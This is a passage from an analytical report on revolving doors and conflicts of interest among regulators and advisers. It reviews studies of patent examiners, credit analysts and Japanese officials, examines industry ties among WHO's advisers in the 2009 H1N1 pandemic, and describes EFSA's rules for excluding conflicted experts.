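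Kempf also found signs of favours. Optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's chances of a bank job overall, but optimism about one bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire the analyst. In her 2017 draft, Kempf argues that the incentive to be accurate is still stronger, because most analysts joined banks whose deals they had not recently rated. Of the 66 who moved to a prestigious bank, only 14 had rated its products in their last year at Moody's. This is a reasonable argument about the average analyst, but it also means that the evidence on favours comes from very few people.

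A more serious limitation is that Kempf measured each analyst against her colleagues. On average, Moody's changed the ratings in her sample by 2.69 notches on a 21-step scale within three years, and inflated ratings of such products contributed to the financial crisis. If every analyst in the office was too generous, even the most accurate may have been lenient, and comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

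An analyst may also have reasons to be lenient that are unrelated to leaving. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016), in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, examined Moody's reports on corporate debt and found that the agency was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. This is perhaps to be expected, because the companies that an agency rates pay its fees. A ban on outside jobs would therefore leave some of the reward for leniency in place, and a study that looks only at people who leave will miss it.

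### Lawyers and bank supervisors

Studies of SEC lawyers and bank supervisors mostly support the view that employers want strict officials. DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) studied the lawyers who bring the SEC's civil cases and found, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann, that private law firms defending companies against the SEC tended to hire the harsher of these lawyers. This makes sense because a defence firm needs people who can win cases, and a lawyer who has let many defendants off lightly has not shown that she can.

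However, Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that the finding is not specific to the defendant. A lawyer could have been harsh in general and still have gone easy on the one firm she hoped to join, as the patent examiners seem to have done. Kempf adds that nobody knows the ideal level of harshness for an SEC case. A lawyer with a harsh record may be excellent or overzealous, and the outcome of the case does not always show which.

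Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied the careers of bank regulators. According to Kempf, they found that leniency went together with worse prospects of a job in finance, the opposite of what the implicit bribe hypothesis predicts. But Tabakovic and Wollmann class this with studies that compare different states or periods, while their own compares individual decisions. Comparing states or periods leaves room for another explanation. When supervision becomes stricter, banks need more people who understand the rules, and former supervisors are obvious candidates. Strictness and hiring would then rise together even if no supervisor was considering her next job.

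Shive and Forster (2017) studied the employers. In their sample of 994 listed financial firms, 31% had a director or senior executive who had once worked for a financial regulator. Kempf reports their finding that firms took significantly less risk after hiring former regulators. This suggests that firms hire them for their expertise in managing risk, since a firm that wanted protection from its supervisor would probably use it to take more risk. The firm may also have already decided to be more careful and hired a former regulator as part of that plan. Either way, the finding does not show how the regulator had treated the firm before the hire, because it covers only what the firm did afterwards.

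### What Japanese firms and ministries gain

Incerti's study of Japan also measures what happens after officials leave government, and the benefits to the companies that hire them look much more like access than expertise. His data include more than 12,000 first jobs after government, about half of them at companies and half at non-profit or public corporations. Companies that hired former officials received roughly 3 billion yen in extra government loans in the second and third years after the hire, but the effect disappeared by the fifth. The extra loans followed hires from the finance ministry and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, while hires from other ministries had no visible effect.

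Investors seem to value these connections. When a newspaper announced that a very senior official was joining a company as an adviser, manager or executive, the share price rose about 2.2% more than expected from market movements. There was almost no reaction when the official became a board director, a role that involves supervising the company more than dealing with the ministry.

The ministries also benefit, because the moves make recruitment easier and let them keep informal influence over the organisations where their former staff work. Ministries also appear to pay for some of these jobs through contracts, since a former official on a non-profit's board was worth about 50 million yen in additional contracts. A ministry that gains this much has little reason to stop the moves, and a model with only an official and a company leaves out this incentive.

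When Incerti required the comparison companies to resemble the hiring companies for two years before the hire instead of one, the loan results were similar but no longer statistically significant for hires as a whole, which makes them less certain. The study also has no data on how the officials treated these companies while still in government. It is therefore good evidence that officials help former colleagues who have left, but provides little evidence about whether the hope of a job had made anyone's earlier decisions more lenient.

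### When leniency appears

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kempf noticed that studies of how officials treated their future employers tend to find leniency, while studies that compare officials' careers in general tend to find that employers reward strictness or skill. She cites further examples from the stock market, including Lourie (2014), which found that analysts became more optimistic about a company that was about to hire them and more pessimistic about other companies.

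The same inspector can show both patterns. She has reason to do good work in nearly all her cases, because any employer may hear of it, and reason to be lenient only with the few organisations she might soon join. The patent examiners and the Moody's analysts both seem to have behaved this way. An agency could therefore have better inspectors on average because of the revolving door and still get its worst findings when they inspect organisations that might soon hire them.

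The groups also differ in ways that may affect how much leniency there is.

| Officials | Who could expose a lenient decision | What the later employer probably wants | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Almost nobody, as few patents reach a court judgment | Easy approvals, and knowledge of the office | More approvals for later employers |
| Analysts of corporate debt | Other agencies that rate the same company | A good rating, and financial skill | Slightly inflated ratings for later employers |
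| Analysts of securitised products | A separate team that revises ratings | Skill in judging deals, and sometimes a favour | Banks prefer accurate analysts, but each also rewards optimism about its own deals |
| SEC lawyers | Colleagues and judges who see the case | A skilled opponent | Defence firms prefer harsher lawyers |

How much discretion an inspector has probably matters. A patent examiner decides more or less alone. At Moody's, a lead analyst proposes a rating and a committee decides, which should make favours harder. But Kempf cites research that attributes 30% of the variation in a company's bond ratings to the individual analyst. One person can still influence a committee's decision, especially if that person gathered the evidence the committee sees.

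Later checks may help too, since the effect was larger for patents than for corporate ratings. But they did not prevent favours at the rating agencies, where anyone could compare an analyst's rating with a competitor's. An analyst who expects to leave within a year may not care much about the result of a later review.

The employer's needs may be the most important difference between the groups. A firm that defends clients in court profits from a former official's skill in fighting cases, which a lenient record suggests the official lacks, whereas a firm that files hundreds of applications with the same office profits directly from each lenient decision. Most employers want both skill and leniency to some degree. The studies cannot show how much each condition contributes, because they cover few groups and those groups differ in several ways at once.

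The answer may differ between agencies. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that whether the revolving door looks desirable can depend on which agency or department researchers study. Results can be mixed even within one agency. The SEC's lawyers seem to benefit from being tough, but the article also cites Randall and Thomas (2019), who contend that movement among the heads of the SEC's divisions may expose regulators to cultural biases.

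### From national agencies to international bodies

Nearly all of these data come from national agencies or private companies, and most are American. Incerti lists the revolving door's effects in international arenas among the questions researchers still need to study. Anything the evidence suggests about the IAEA, EFSA or WHO is therefore an inference from bodies that work differently.

An EFSA employee who hopes for an industry job has less power than a patent examiner, because a panel of outside scientists adopts EFSA's opinions. She can still influence those opinions through the papers she prepares, much as a lead analyst at Moody's influences a rating. Outsiders can seldom check an IAEA inspector's work, as with a patent examiner's, but her colleagues can re-examine the evidence from seals, cameras and samples. Her likely next employer is also a government, and none of these studies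 measures whether governments reward inspectors for leniency towards them.

Better records might not settle the matter, because the patent study needed about a million applications and international bodies make far fewer decisions. Suppose an international body made 100 decisions about parties that later hired the inspector, and its normal approval rate was 63%. Chance alone could easily move the rate in those 100 decisions by up to 9 points in either direction, so a bias as large as the 8.5 points at the patent office could go unnoticed.

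## Whether advisers' industry ties changed WHO's advice in the 2009 influenza pandemic

International bodies make too few decisions for a statistical test like the one on patents, but a single disputed decision can leave plenty of evidence. On 11 June 2009, WHO declared a pandemic of a new influenza virus, known as H1N1 or swine flu. By the end of that year, critics in the press and in European politics were accusing WHO of acting to benefit companies that made influenza vaccines and drugs. An expert committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, investigated WHO's conduct. WHO published the committee's report, often called the Fineberg review, as *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* in 2011.

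### From drug guidance to vaccine orders

In October 2002 WHO brought influenza experts to Geneva to discuss how countries should use vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic. Representatives of two manufacturers, Roche and Aventis Pasteur, also attended, according to *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a joint investigation by the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. WHO published the resulting guidelines in 2004. In the section on antivirals, it advised governments to consider how they would secure a supply, and warned that any country planning to use the drugs would have to stockpile them because so little was available. Roche made one of these drugs, oseltamivir (Tamiflu), and GlaxoSmithKline made its main rival, zanamivir (Relenza).

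Governments in those years mostly feared H5N1, a bird flu virus that killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Many countries followed WHO's advice, and some of the richer ones built large stockpiles.

H1N1 spread fast and usually caused mild illness. On 25 April 2009 Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, convened an Emergency Committee of outside experts and declared an international emergency. WHO's alert scale had six phases, and phase 6 meant a pandemic. WHO moved to phase 5 on 29 April, when nine countries had reported infections. By 11 June, when it moved to phase 6, 74 countries and territories had confirmed cases, according to *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which is not part of the EU.

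Between those two dates WHO changed its public description of a pandemic. On 4 May its website still described a pandemic as involving worldwide epidemics "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO deleted the phrase later that day and soon added that pandemics could be mild or severe, without telling readers that it had changed the text.

WHO's declaration of a pandemic activated "sleeping contracts" that several European governments had signed to buy vaccine. *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, a BMJ editorial (Godlee, 2010), cites a figure from Flynn's inquiry in which the investment bank JP Morgan put the industry's profits from vaccines alone at $7 billion to $10 billion. The pandemic killed far fewer people than experts had feared. A year later, France and the UK were trying to get out of their vaccine contracts and sell unused doses, while Poland had not bought any vaccine.

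WHO's 2004 guidance encouraged governments to stockpile antivirals, and its 2009 pandemic declaration activated contracts for vaccines. Critics often treated the two as one affair, but an adviser's income from Roche matters mainly to the antiviral guidance, and income from a vaccine manufacturer matters mainly to the declaration.

### What the journalists documented

Cohen and Carter found that all three named authors of the annexes to the 2004 guidelines had ties to manufacturers.

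| Author | Subject of his annex | Ties | What he had disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred Hayden | Antivirals | Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy when he wrote the guidance and when WHO published it; GlaxoSmithKline paid him until 2002 | Confirmed the payments to the journalists and said experts filled in declarations for the 2002 meeting |
| Arnold Monto | Vaccines | Fees and research support from Roche and GlaxoSmithKline; research funding from ViroPharma | Declared these ties openly between 2000 and 2004 |
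| Karl Nicholson | Pandemic influenza | Travel money and fees from Roche and GlaxoSmithKline; consultancy fees from three other companies | Declared ties in the BMJ and *The Lancet* in 2003; said his financial relations with Roche ended in 2001 |

WHO published none of this with the guidelines. Yet under its 2003 rules, people with a conflict of interest were supposed to stay out of the work it affected, or in some cases the whole discussion. When Cohen and Carter asked to see the guideline authors' declarations of interest, Chan's office refused. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Hayden had told WHO about his income from Roche or, if he had, why WHO still let him write the advice on Roche's product.

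WHO was even less open about the Emergency Committee, keeping all the members' names secret while it sat, except that of the chair, John Mackenzie. The journalists established that Monto was also a member, along with John Wood and Masato Tashiro, who both worked for public institutions. GlaxoSmithKline, which sold a pandemic vaccine as well as zanamivir, paid Monto $3,000 in speaker's fees in 2009. Wood had no personal conflict, but his institute worked closely with manufacturers because it tested and set standards for their products.

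The secrecy also harmed people outside the committee. David Salisbury chaired WHO's standing group of vaccine advisers, whose names and interests WHO did publish. He told the BMJ that journalists had abused members of his group over decisions the group had not advised on.

Flynn's report came out the same week as the BMJ investigation. He accused WHO and European health authorities of wasting large sums, distorting the priorities of health services and frightening people without good reason. He also objected that WHO had kept its highest alert in place after evidence showed that most cases were mild. He described commercial influence as suspected or possible, and complained that WHO's secrecy left journalists as the only source of information. The Assembly adopted his resolution on 24 June 2010 by 60 votes to one, with one abstention, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO flu misconduct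 debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010). In the draft, he asked health authorities to publish every expert's interests and to exclude anyone with a conflict from sensitive decisions.

Godlee, the BMJ's editor, went further than Flynn. She wrote that it was important to know that WHO's key decisions were free from commercial influence, and that the investigation had found this "was far from the case". The investigation found that companies had paid some advisers and that WHO had not disclosed the payments. It found no decision that WHO would have made differently without them.

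### WHO's defence

Chan replied in a letter that the BMJ published as *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* (2010). She agreed that WHO needed stricter rules on its dealings with industry and said it was already working on them. But she denied that commercial interests had entered her decisions even for a second.

She said she had withheld the committee members' names to protect them from commercial and other pressure, and had always meant to publish the names once the committee finished. The members welcomed this. The concern about pressure is reasonable, since a manufacturer whose contract depended on phase 6 would have had good reason to lobby anyone who could help bring it about. However, secrecy does not address ties that advisers already have to the manufacturer, and it stops outsiders from noticing them.

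Chan argued mainly that the decision to declare phase 6 followed from facts about the virus. Under WHO's 2009 plan, phase 6 required sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions. Laboratories had identified a new virus to which most people had little immunity, and national authorities were reporting where it spread. Chan wrote that such criteria are hard to bend, whatever someone's motive. She also rejected the charge that WHO had exaggerated the danger, because when she announced the decision on 11 June she had said that deaths were few and that she did not expect a sudden jump in severe cases. WHO described the pandemic as moderate from that day.

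On the change of definition, Chan pointed out that WHO finished the 2009 plan in February, after two years of consultation and before anyone knew of the new virus. *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010) compared it with the 2005 plan and found one relevant difference. The 2005 plan had footnotes that listed severity of illness among the factors WHO might consider when choosing between phases 3, 4 and 5, and the 2009 plan dropped them.

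Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, defended the advisers in *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010), an article in CIDRAP News, which his centre publishes. He argued that few researchers had specialised in influenza antivirals, so it was no surprise that they had worked with the drugs' manufacturers. To exclude them, he said, would be "to exclude the universe of expertise". He added that nobody had produced evidence that any of the advisers had acted improperly.

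### The Fineberg review

Fineberg's committee had access to WHO's internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers, company representatives and critics, including Flynn and Godlee. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions. It also concluded that WHO had delayed declaring phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, which does not fit the charge that WHO rushed the declaration to help manufacturers.

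The committee thought critics were judging WHO with hindsight. Its most striking figures came from a study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June 2009. Of these, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of the critically ill patients died. Many patients were young, whereas seasonal influenza mostly kills older people. These figures explain why doctors were worried, but they cover only people already in hospital, so they are weak evidence of the risk to everyone infected. The study was not published until later in 2009, although WHO had been hearing about severe cases from Mexico by telephone since April.

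The Fineberg review largely supports the critics on disclosure. WHO lacked a sufficiently robust and open procedure for handling its advisers' conflicts of interest, and it dealt with those on the Emergency Committee too late. Five committee members and one adviser had declared potential conflicts, but WHO considered none serious enough to exclude anyone. The public learned this only on 10 August 2010, when WHO declared the pandemic over. Fineberg's committee accepted that WHO had kept the names secret to protect the members, but found that the secrecy had made people suspect WHO of hiding something. WHO had also taken almost five months to answer the allegation that it declared phase 6 to benefit the industry.

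The review committee was not entirely separate from the people it was judging. Cohen and Carter reported that 13 of its original 29 members were on the list of experts from which WHO chose the Emergency Committee. Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee, was an original member of the review committee and later resigned and appeared before it as a witness. But the review committee criticised WHO's secrecy, its handling of conflicts of interest and its unexplained changes to the website, which a panel trying to protect WHO would be unlikely to do. Its finding on commercial influence therefore deserves considerable weight, though an investigation of this kind is better at finding pressure or a bargain than an unconscious preference, which leaves no incriminating documents.

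### Existing ties, hidden ties and changed decisions

The accusation combines three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. It is certain that the experts had industry ties, because they confirmed the ties or had published them.

WHO did not disclose the experts' industry ties to readers of the 2004 guidelines, but the experts had mostly disclosed them elsewhere. Monto and Nicholson had declared theirs in medical journals, and all three authors said that WHO required participants in its meetings to fill in declarations. However, Steven Miles, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, told CIDRAP News that officials in countries such as Thailand or Nepal might not have access to the medical journals. These officials also relied most on WHO, because their countries could not always check the evidence themselves.

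The third claim, that the ties changed WHO's decisions, has the least support. Whether they did may differ between the pandemic declaration and the drug guidance.

A committee without industry ties would very probably also have advised WHO to declare a pandemic, given how widely the virus had spread by June. Severity could have changed that advice only if WHO had treated it as a condition for the declaration. The 1999 plan came close to this, as WHO was to declare a pandemic when serious illness and death were likely in at least part of the population. But the 2005 plan already defined phase 6 by increased and sustained transmission among the general public. H1N1 would have met that definition too, so WHO could probably have made the declaration without changing its wording in 2009.

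The Emergency Committee and WHO had more freedom in other decisions, such as how to describe the danger and how long to stay at phase 6. Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's pandemic preparedness until 2007, thought in hindsight that the early move to phase 6 had been unnecessary and that WHO had missed the signs of a mild pandemic in the southern hemisphere. He may be right, but industry ties are not the only possible cause of excessive caution. Fineberg's committee stressed that public health officials would rather prepare too much than too little. Flynn himself noted that policymakers may choose whatever best protects them from blame. An official who orders too much vaccine faces an inquiry into waste rather than the inquiry into deaths that may follow from ordering too little.

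The 2004 guidance left its author much more room for judgement, and the evidence for the drugs was weaker than a recommendation to stockpile them might suggest. A US Food and Drug Administration advisory committee had voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir. Pekka Kurki, who helped assess oseltamivir for the European regulator, told the BMJ that its effects were "clear but not very impressive" and that trials had not shown an effect on serious complications. An expert with no income from Roche might have emphasised these doubts more.

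An expert without industry ties might have given the same advice. Vaccine takes months to produce, and antivirals were one of the few treatments that a country could buy before a pandemic began. Managers at the US Food and Drug Administration overruled their own committee and approved the antiviral zanamivir. Michael Elashoff, the statistician who had reviewed the drug for the agency, said they wanted something on the market in case of a pandemic. If he is right, officials with no reported ties to the manufacturer came to much the same view as Hayden.

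The recommendation itself proves little about whether industry ties swayed its author, as an invented example shows. Suppose an expert swayed by such ties had a 95% chance of recommending stockpiling, and an unswayed expert an 80% chance. A reader who initially put the probability that the author was swayed at 50% should then raise it to only about 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). The recommendation would be much stronger evidence if few unswayed experts would have made it. Testing this would require giving experts with and without ties the evidence available in 2004 and comparing their advice.

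The Fineberg review was asked to assess the International Health Regulations and the response to the 2009 pandemic, so its finding of no commercial influence is much better evidence about the pandemic declaration than about the antiviral guidance from five years earlier. The case that industry ties biased the declaration is weak, and bias in the antiviral guidance remains unproven.

### Payment now and a job later

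The evidence on patent examiners and credit analysts cannot fill this gap, because a person who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to please that company in particular. Monto and Nicholson had concurrent ties to two competitors, Roche and GlaxoSmithKline. Such ties give an adviser little reason to prefer one company's drug to the other's, but possibly some reason to think well of antivirals in general. Comparing how an adviser treated different manufacturers could miss that bias entirely.

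Companies also tend to choose speakers who already think highly of their products, so a paid expert who gives favourable advice may have held the same opinion before he was paid. Nor is the size of a payment a reliable guide to its influence. A fee of $3,000 is small for a senior professor, but it may be part of a long relationship that includes research funding, invitations and friendships.

Industry ties that an expert has while giving advice are in one respect easier to manage than the hope of a future industry job, because the expert can declare or end them. A cooling-off period after the advice would not address a fee the expert has already received. Because outside advisers usually have a main job elsewhere, WHO could require them to give up company fees without leaving them unemployed.

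Barbara Mintzes, a researcher on drug promotion at the University of British Columbia, proposed in the BMJ investigation that WHO consult experts with industry ties but keep them off decision-making committees. Nicholson warned that excluding them from discussion could deprive WHO of important new information. Her proposal largely meets his objection, since the experts could still present what they know. It works less well where the person who summarises the evidence effectively shapes the decision, as Hayden did when he wrote the section on antivirals. EFSA screens its experts more strictly than WHO does, so its experience is a better test of whether screening leaves enough of them.

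### What WHO changed

Fineberg's committee recommended that WHO publish the names, backgrounds and relevant relationships of Emergency Committee members when it proposes to appoint them, and let the public comment during a probationary period. It also wanted clear standards for disqualifying an expert, clear grounds for exceptions, and an ethics officer. It accepted that the discussions should stay confidential so that members could speak freely. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, urged those states to support all 15 of the committee's recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*.

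WHO has since become more open about who advises it. It named the members of its Emergency Committee on COVID-19 while the committee was still sitting, and it now publishes the names and short biographies of many proposed advisers for comment before they meet. This lets outsiders point out ties that an expert did not declare, but WHO still has to decide which ties disqualify someone.

In 2016 the Assembly adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which governs WHO's dealings with companies, charities, universities and other outside organisations. Under the framework, WHO does not accept staff on secondment from companies, who would work at WHO while still employed by the company. This rule does not prevent WHO from hiring someone who has resigned from a company, and it would not have applied to Hayden or Monto, who were outside advisers.

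The International Health Regulations have also changed, through amendments that the Assembly adopted in 2024 and that took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. When declaring an emergency, the Director-General must now tell member states who sits on the Emergency Committee and what its views are. The amendments also create a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a disease must not only spread widely but also exceed the capacity of health systems and cause substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so.

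In June 2009 hospitals in most countries were coping, so under these rules Chan's advisers would have had to argue about how severe H1N1 was likely to become. The rules therefore answer the complaint that WHO could declare a pandemic without considering severity. But forecasting severity requires more judgement than counting affected regions, so an adviser's ties could influence the result more.

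## Whether EFSA can exclude experts with industry ties and still find enough of them

EFSA publishes a table that fixes in advance which ties exclude an expert, whereas WHO judged its advisers' ties case by case and mostly in private. In some fields, EFSA's rules have reportedly made as many as 30% of experts ineligible. Campaigners still find that around half the scientists on its panels have conflicts of interest. Both figures can be accurate because EFSA and its critics count different ties.

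### From application to opinion

EFSA recruits scientists for its panels through open calls. The legal criteria are scientific expertise, independence, and a mix of disciplines and languages, according to the *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence* (2023), which EFSA commissioned from the consultancy Economisti Associati. The work is largely honorary, so panel members keep their main jobs, often at universities or public institutes. The panel on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) has 16 members.

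A smaller working group usually writes a draft opinion, which the panel then discusses and adopts. Every panel member has an equal say, so EFSA argues that no single expert can unduly influence a decision. This argument is more convincing for the vote than for the draft, because the experts who write the draft can steer the panel, much as lead analysts do at Moody's. EFSA therefore has good reason to screen working groups as well as panels, as it already does.

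### The screening, step by step

Under the current rules, set out in EFSA's *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025), an expert files a separate declaration for each group she wants to join. She declares her own ties from the past five years and those of her spouse or registered partner and of any parents or children who depend on her financially. She also states roughly what share of her income comes from each role, and reports any change within 45 days. The share matters because a consultancy that provides more than a quarter of her annual income counts as employment.

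An officer on the scientific side assesses the declaration. EFSA's legal department then checks the assessment against the same criteria and can overrule it. This check is useful because a scientific unit with a deadline and a seat to fill has much more reason to be lenient than the legal department does.

The result depends on the kind of tie, when it ended, and usually whether it overlaps with the group's task.

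| Tie | Current | Ended less than two years ago | Ended two to five years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job in the food industry or with a lobby group that EFSA's work concerns | Bars her from all groups | Bars her from all groups | Bars her only from chairing |
| Shares in a food or feed company | Bars her from all groups | No restriction | No restriction |
| Consultancy for a company on the group's subject | Bars her from the group | Bars her from the group | No restriction |
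| Consultancy for a company on another subject within EFSA's remit | Recusal from overlapping agenda items | No restriction | No restriction |
| Research in the group's field with more than 25% private money | Bars her from the group | Bars her from the group | No restriction |
| Patent on one of many items the group reviews | Bars her from chairing; recusal from that item | No restriction | No restriction |
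| Patent that is the group's main subject | Bars her from the group | Bars her from the group | Bars her from the group |

The rule on shares looks odd beside the others, because a scientist who sold her shares in a food company last week may join a panel immediately, while one who gave the same company a day's advice on the panel's subject has to wait two years. Selling the shares ends the financial interest, whereas a consultant may hope for more work. But nothing stops the former shareholder from planning to buy shares again when she leaves the panel.

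EFSA mostly does not treat work for universities and public authorities as a conflict of interest if it serves the public interest. The exception is risk management, which means deciding what to do about a risk or advising those who decide. An official who helped her ministry decide whether to restrict a pesticide cannot assess the same pesticide at EFSA for the next two years. Experts also may not review their own studies.

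EFSA can still invite excluded experts to serve as hearing experts, who present information and answer questions but do not draft, vote or join the discussion of the opinion. EFSA publishes their declarations of interest without screening them. Barbara Mintzes proposed much the same arrangement for WHO. If the hearing expert role is too limited, EFSA can grant a waiver that lets the person join a working group, provided their expertise is essential and no suitable alternative exists. It does not grant waivers to people with a current industry job or investment. Economisti Associati found that EFSA granted waivers for about 0.2% of the declarations it screened in 2022.

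The penalties for hiding a conflict range from a reprimand to dismissal with a ban of up to ten years. EFSA checks a random sample of declarations twice a year and can ask to see an expert's tax declaration. Economisti Associati counted only six serious omissions between 2018 and 2022, but doubted that the checks could detect deliberate ones. Staff compared each declaration with documents such as the expert's own CV, so an expert who left a consultancy out of both would have passed.

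### What counts as a conflict

EFSA's rules were looser when the criticism began. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors examined EFSA and three other EU agencies and found that they did not always assess and manage declared interests adequately. The European Parliament, which approves EFSA's accounts each year, delayed its approval that year over the same issue. EFSA introduced new rules for assessing experts the same year.

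In 2013, Corporate Europe Observatory found that 122 of the 209 scientists on ten EFSA panels and its Scientific Committee, or 58%, had at least one conflict of interest with the commercial sector. Chemistry World's *European Food Safety Agency rebuffs accusations of loopholes* reports EFSA's response. EFSA said the campaigners had assumed that experts should have no commercial ties to any part of its remit, whereas it looked at the ties that mattered for each expert's own panel and role. It said it had cleared all the experts by that standard, so none had a conflict.

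A scientist who advises a sweetener manufacturer and sits on a panel for plant diseases therefore has a conflict under the campaigners' definition but not under EFSA's. EFSA's approach is sensible if the subjects are separate. However, a large company may have products under review by several panels, and a consultant has reason to keep its goodwill even when her contract concerns a different product from the one her panel is reviewing.

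In 2017 Corporate Europe Observatory found that 46% of EFSA's experts had direct or indirect financial conflicts of interest, Food Packaging Forum reported. On the GMO panel, the group counted 11 of 19 members with conflicts in 2012–15 and 8 of 18 in 2015–18, according to *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* (2024), an article by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops. In a panel this small, ordinary turnover could easily account for a difference of three people.

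In June 2017, EFSA adopted a stricter policy that introduced the two-year waiting periods and the 25% limit on private research money. The chair of its board, Jaana Husu-Kallio, defended the policy by saying that "independence is not black and white" (WiredGov, *EFSA reinforces independence policy*, 2017). Martin Pigeon of Corporate Europe Observatory thought it kept the biggest loopholes.

How research money is treated can greatly change the number of experts counted as conflicted. Under EFSA's (2024) policy, company contributions to publicly funded projects do not count towards the 25% limit. Suppose a toxicologist has €200,000 for research in her panel's field. A company gave her €20,000 directly, and the other €180,000 is for an EU project and includes €60,000 from companies. EFSA counts only the €20,000, or 10%, and lets her join. If it also counted the companies' share of the EU project,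 the figure would be 40% and EFSA would exclude her. A campaigner who objects to any commercial funding would list her as conflicted in both cases. Economisti Associati found it unclear how EFSA checks that a funding scheme is public, or how it accounts for the private share in its calculation.

A sub-group of EFSA's Management Board stated that most EFSA experts do research with both public and private money, as national and EU programmes encourage (EFSA, 2023). Excluding everyone with such funding would therefore remove most of the people who now write EFSA's opinions. This is a strong practical objection to banning all commercial ties, although it does not show that the companies' money is harmless. The sub-group wanted a closer look at EFSA's assumption that private contributions to a public project always support the public interest.

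Universities raise a similar difficulty. In 2015 the European Ombudsman concluded that EFSA had failed to ensure that its academic experts declared all relevant information, and recommended that it revise its rules. GMWatch's *EFSA is unaware of the facts, or is seemingly trying to mislead* reports this finding and a later complaint by two campaign groups, Testbiotech and GeneWatch UK, that four experts who assessed GMOs for EFSA were active in organisations close to the biotech industry. One of these organisations was a learned society with funding from Monsanto, Bayer and other companies. Bernhard Url, EFSA's director at the time, considered involvement in it part of the "normal range of activities performed by a scientist". That description fits ordinary membership, but it fits a leading role in a society funded by applicants less well.

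EFSA's current rules count research money that benefits the expert, even if her university manages it, but not the university's other income from companies. *Independence and transparency policies of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, a study for the European Parliament (Vos, Volpato and Bellenghi, 2023), pointed out this gap. Economisti Associati replied that the risk was low and that large universities do not have the information readily available. The second point is more persuasive, because the first relied on the opinion of scientists who would have to follow a rule counting that income.

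In its latest review, Testbiotech examined the GMO panel that EFSA appointed in July 2024. According to GMWatch, it found that almost half of the 16 members were involved in developing genetically engineered plants, and that five had applied for patents on such plants, often with companies. EFSA told *Le Monde* that it would be "unrealistic" to rely on experts with no experience of how these plants are developed and used.

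EFSA is right that developing a plant at a university is a form of expertise, and it need not involve company money. Testbiotech's better argument is that a panel with so many plant developers has fewer seats for ecologists, who would ask different questions. EFSA's screening cannot correct this, because a panel can be one-sided even if no member has a prohibited tie. Testbiotech also alleges that the panel's chair advises industry on EFSA's risk assessments. The rules would bar a chair who currently consults for companies on the panel's subject, so whether they bar the alleged work depends on what it was and how EFSA classified it.

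GMWatch wants EFSA to copy the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which hears experts from the regulated industry but does not let them vote or help write its conclusions. EFSA already limits its hearing experts in this way. The disagreement is about who should be in that category, particularly whether it should include a university scientist who once developed a crop with a company.

### What exclusion costs

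Economisti Associati's *Review of the Decision of the Executive Director* (2021) covers the first two and a half years of the stricter rules, from July 2018. In fields where research is closely linked with industry, such as GMOs, novel foods and flavourings, the rules reportedly made up to 30% of experts ineligible, compared with around 20% in other fields. EFSA partly made up for the loss by using more hearing experts and outside contractors. The consultants concluded that EFSA had become better at detecting conflicts and that the quality of its opinions had not suffered.

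The evidence for that last conclusion is thin. It comes from documents, 19 interviews and 22 replies to a survey of EFSA staff. Twelve of the interviews were with EFSA employees and only three with scientific experts. Employees know how many candidates EFSA has lost, but they are less reliable judges of whether their own agency's work has become worse.

If EFSA excluded 30% of candidates, it would need about 23 otherwise suitable ones to fill 16 seats (16 ÷ 0.7), which should be possible in a large field. Finding enough is harder in narrow specialities. If only two available scientists know a certain flavouring well, and each has a 30% chance of exclusion, EFSA would lose both in 9% of such cases (0.3 × 0.3). The true figure is probably higher, because specialists in a small field often depend on the same few funders.

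The percentage also doesn't measure how good the excluded scientists are. EFSA notes in its policy that interests and experience make someone an expert. If companies consult the best scientists, as defenders of industry ties argue, excluding 30% of the scientists removes more than 30% of the expertise. But exclusion may also remove some bias, if companies choose scientists who already favour their products. Economisti Associati did not measure either effect in its two studies.

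The 2023 evaluation had a broader base, with 37 interviews and 256 survey responses from experts, national bodies and interest groups as well as staff. It confirmed that the pool had shrunk and that suitable experts were becoming harder to find, especially in fields where companies pay for most of the innovation. But EFSA's better reputation had made some scientists keener to work for it. That reputation does not seem to have improved among the general public, since surveys found no rise in trust in the EU's food safety system.

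Applying the rules took four full-time-equivalent staff in 2019, rising to about ten in 2022, partly because a fault in the computer system forced employees to process declarations by hand. Economisti Associati reported a forecast of 6.5 for the following years. This is a modest cost for an agency that set aside nearly €35 million for outsourcing in 2022. A shortage of specialists could cost much more. According to the 2021 review, applicants at other agencies have threatened to challenge decisions in court because the experts who made them lacked specialist knowledge.

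### The 2024 policy and the 2025 rules

Economisti Associati made 21 recommendations in 2023. The board's sub-group backed 14 of them, wanted more analysis of two and doubted the benefit of the other five. EFSA then revised its policy in June 2024 and the detailed rules in March 2025.

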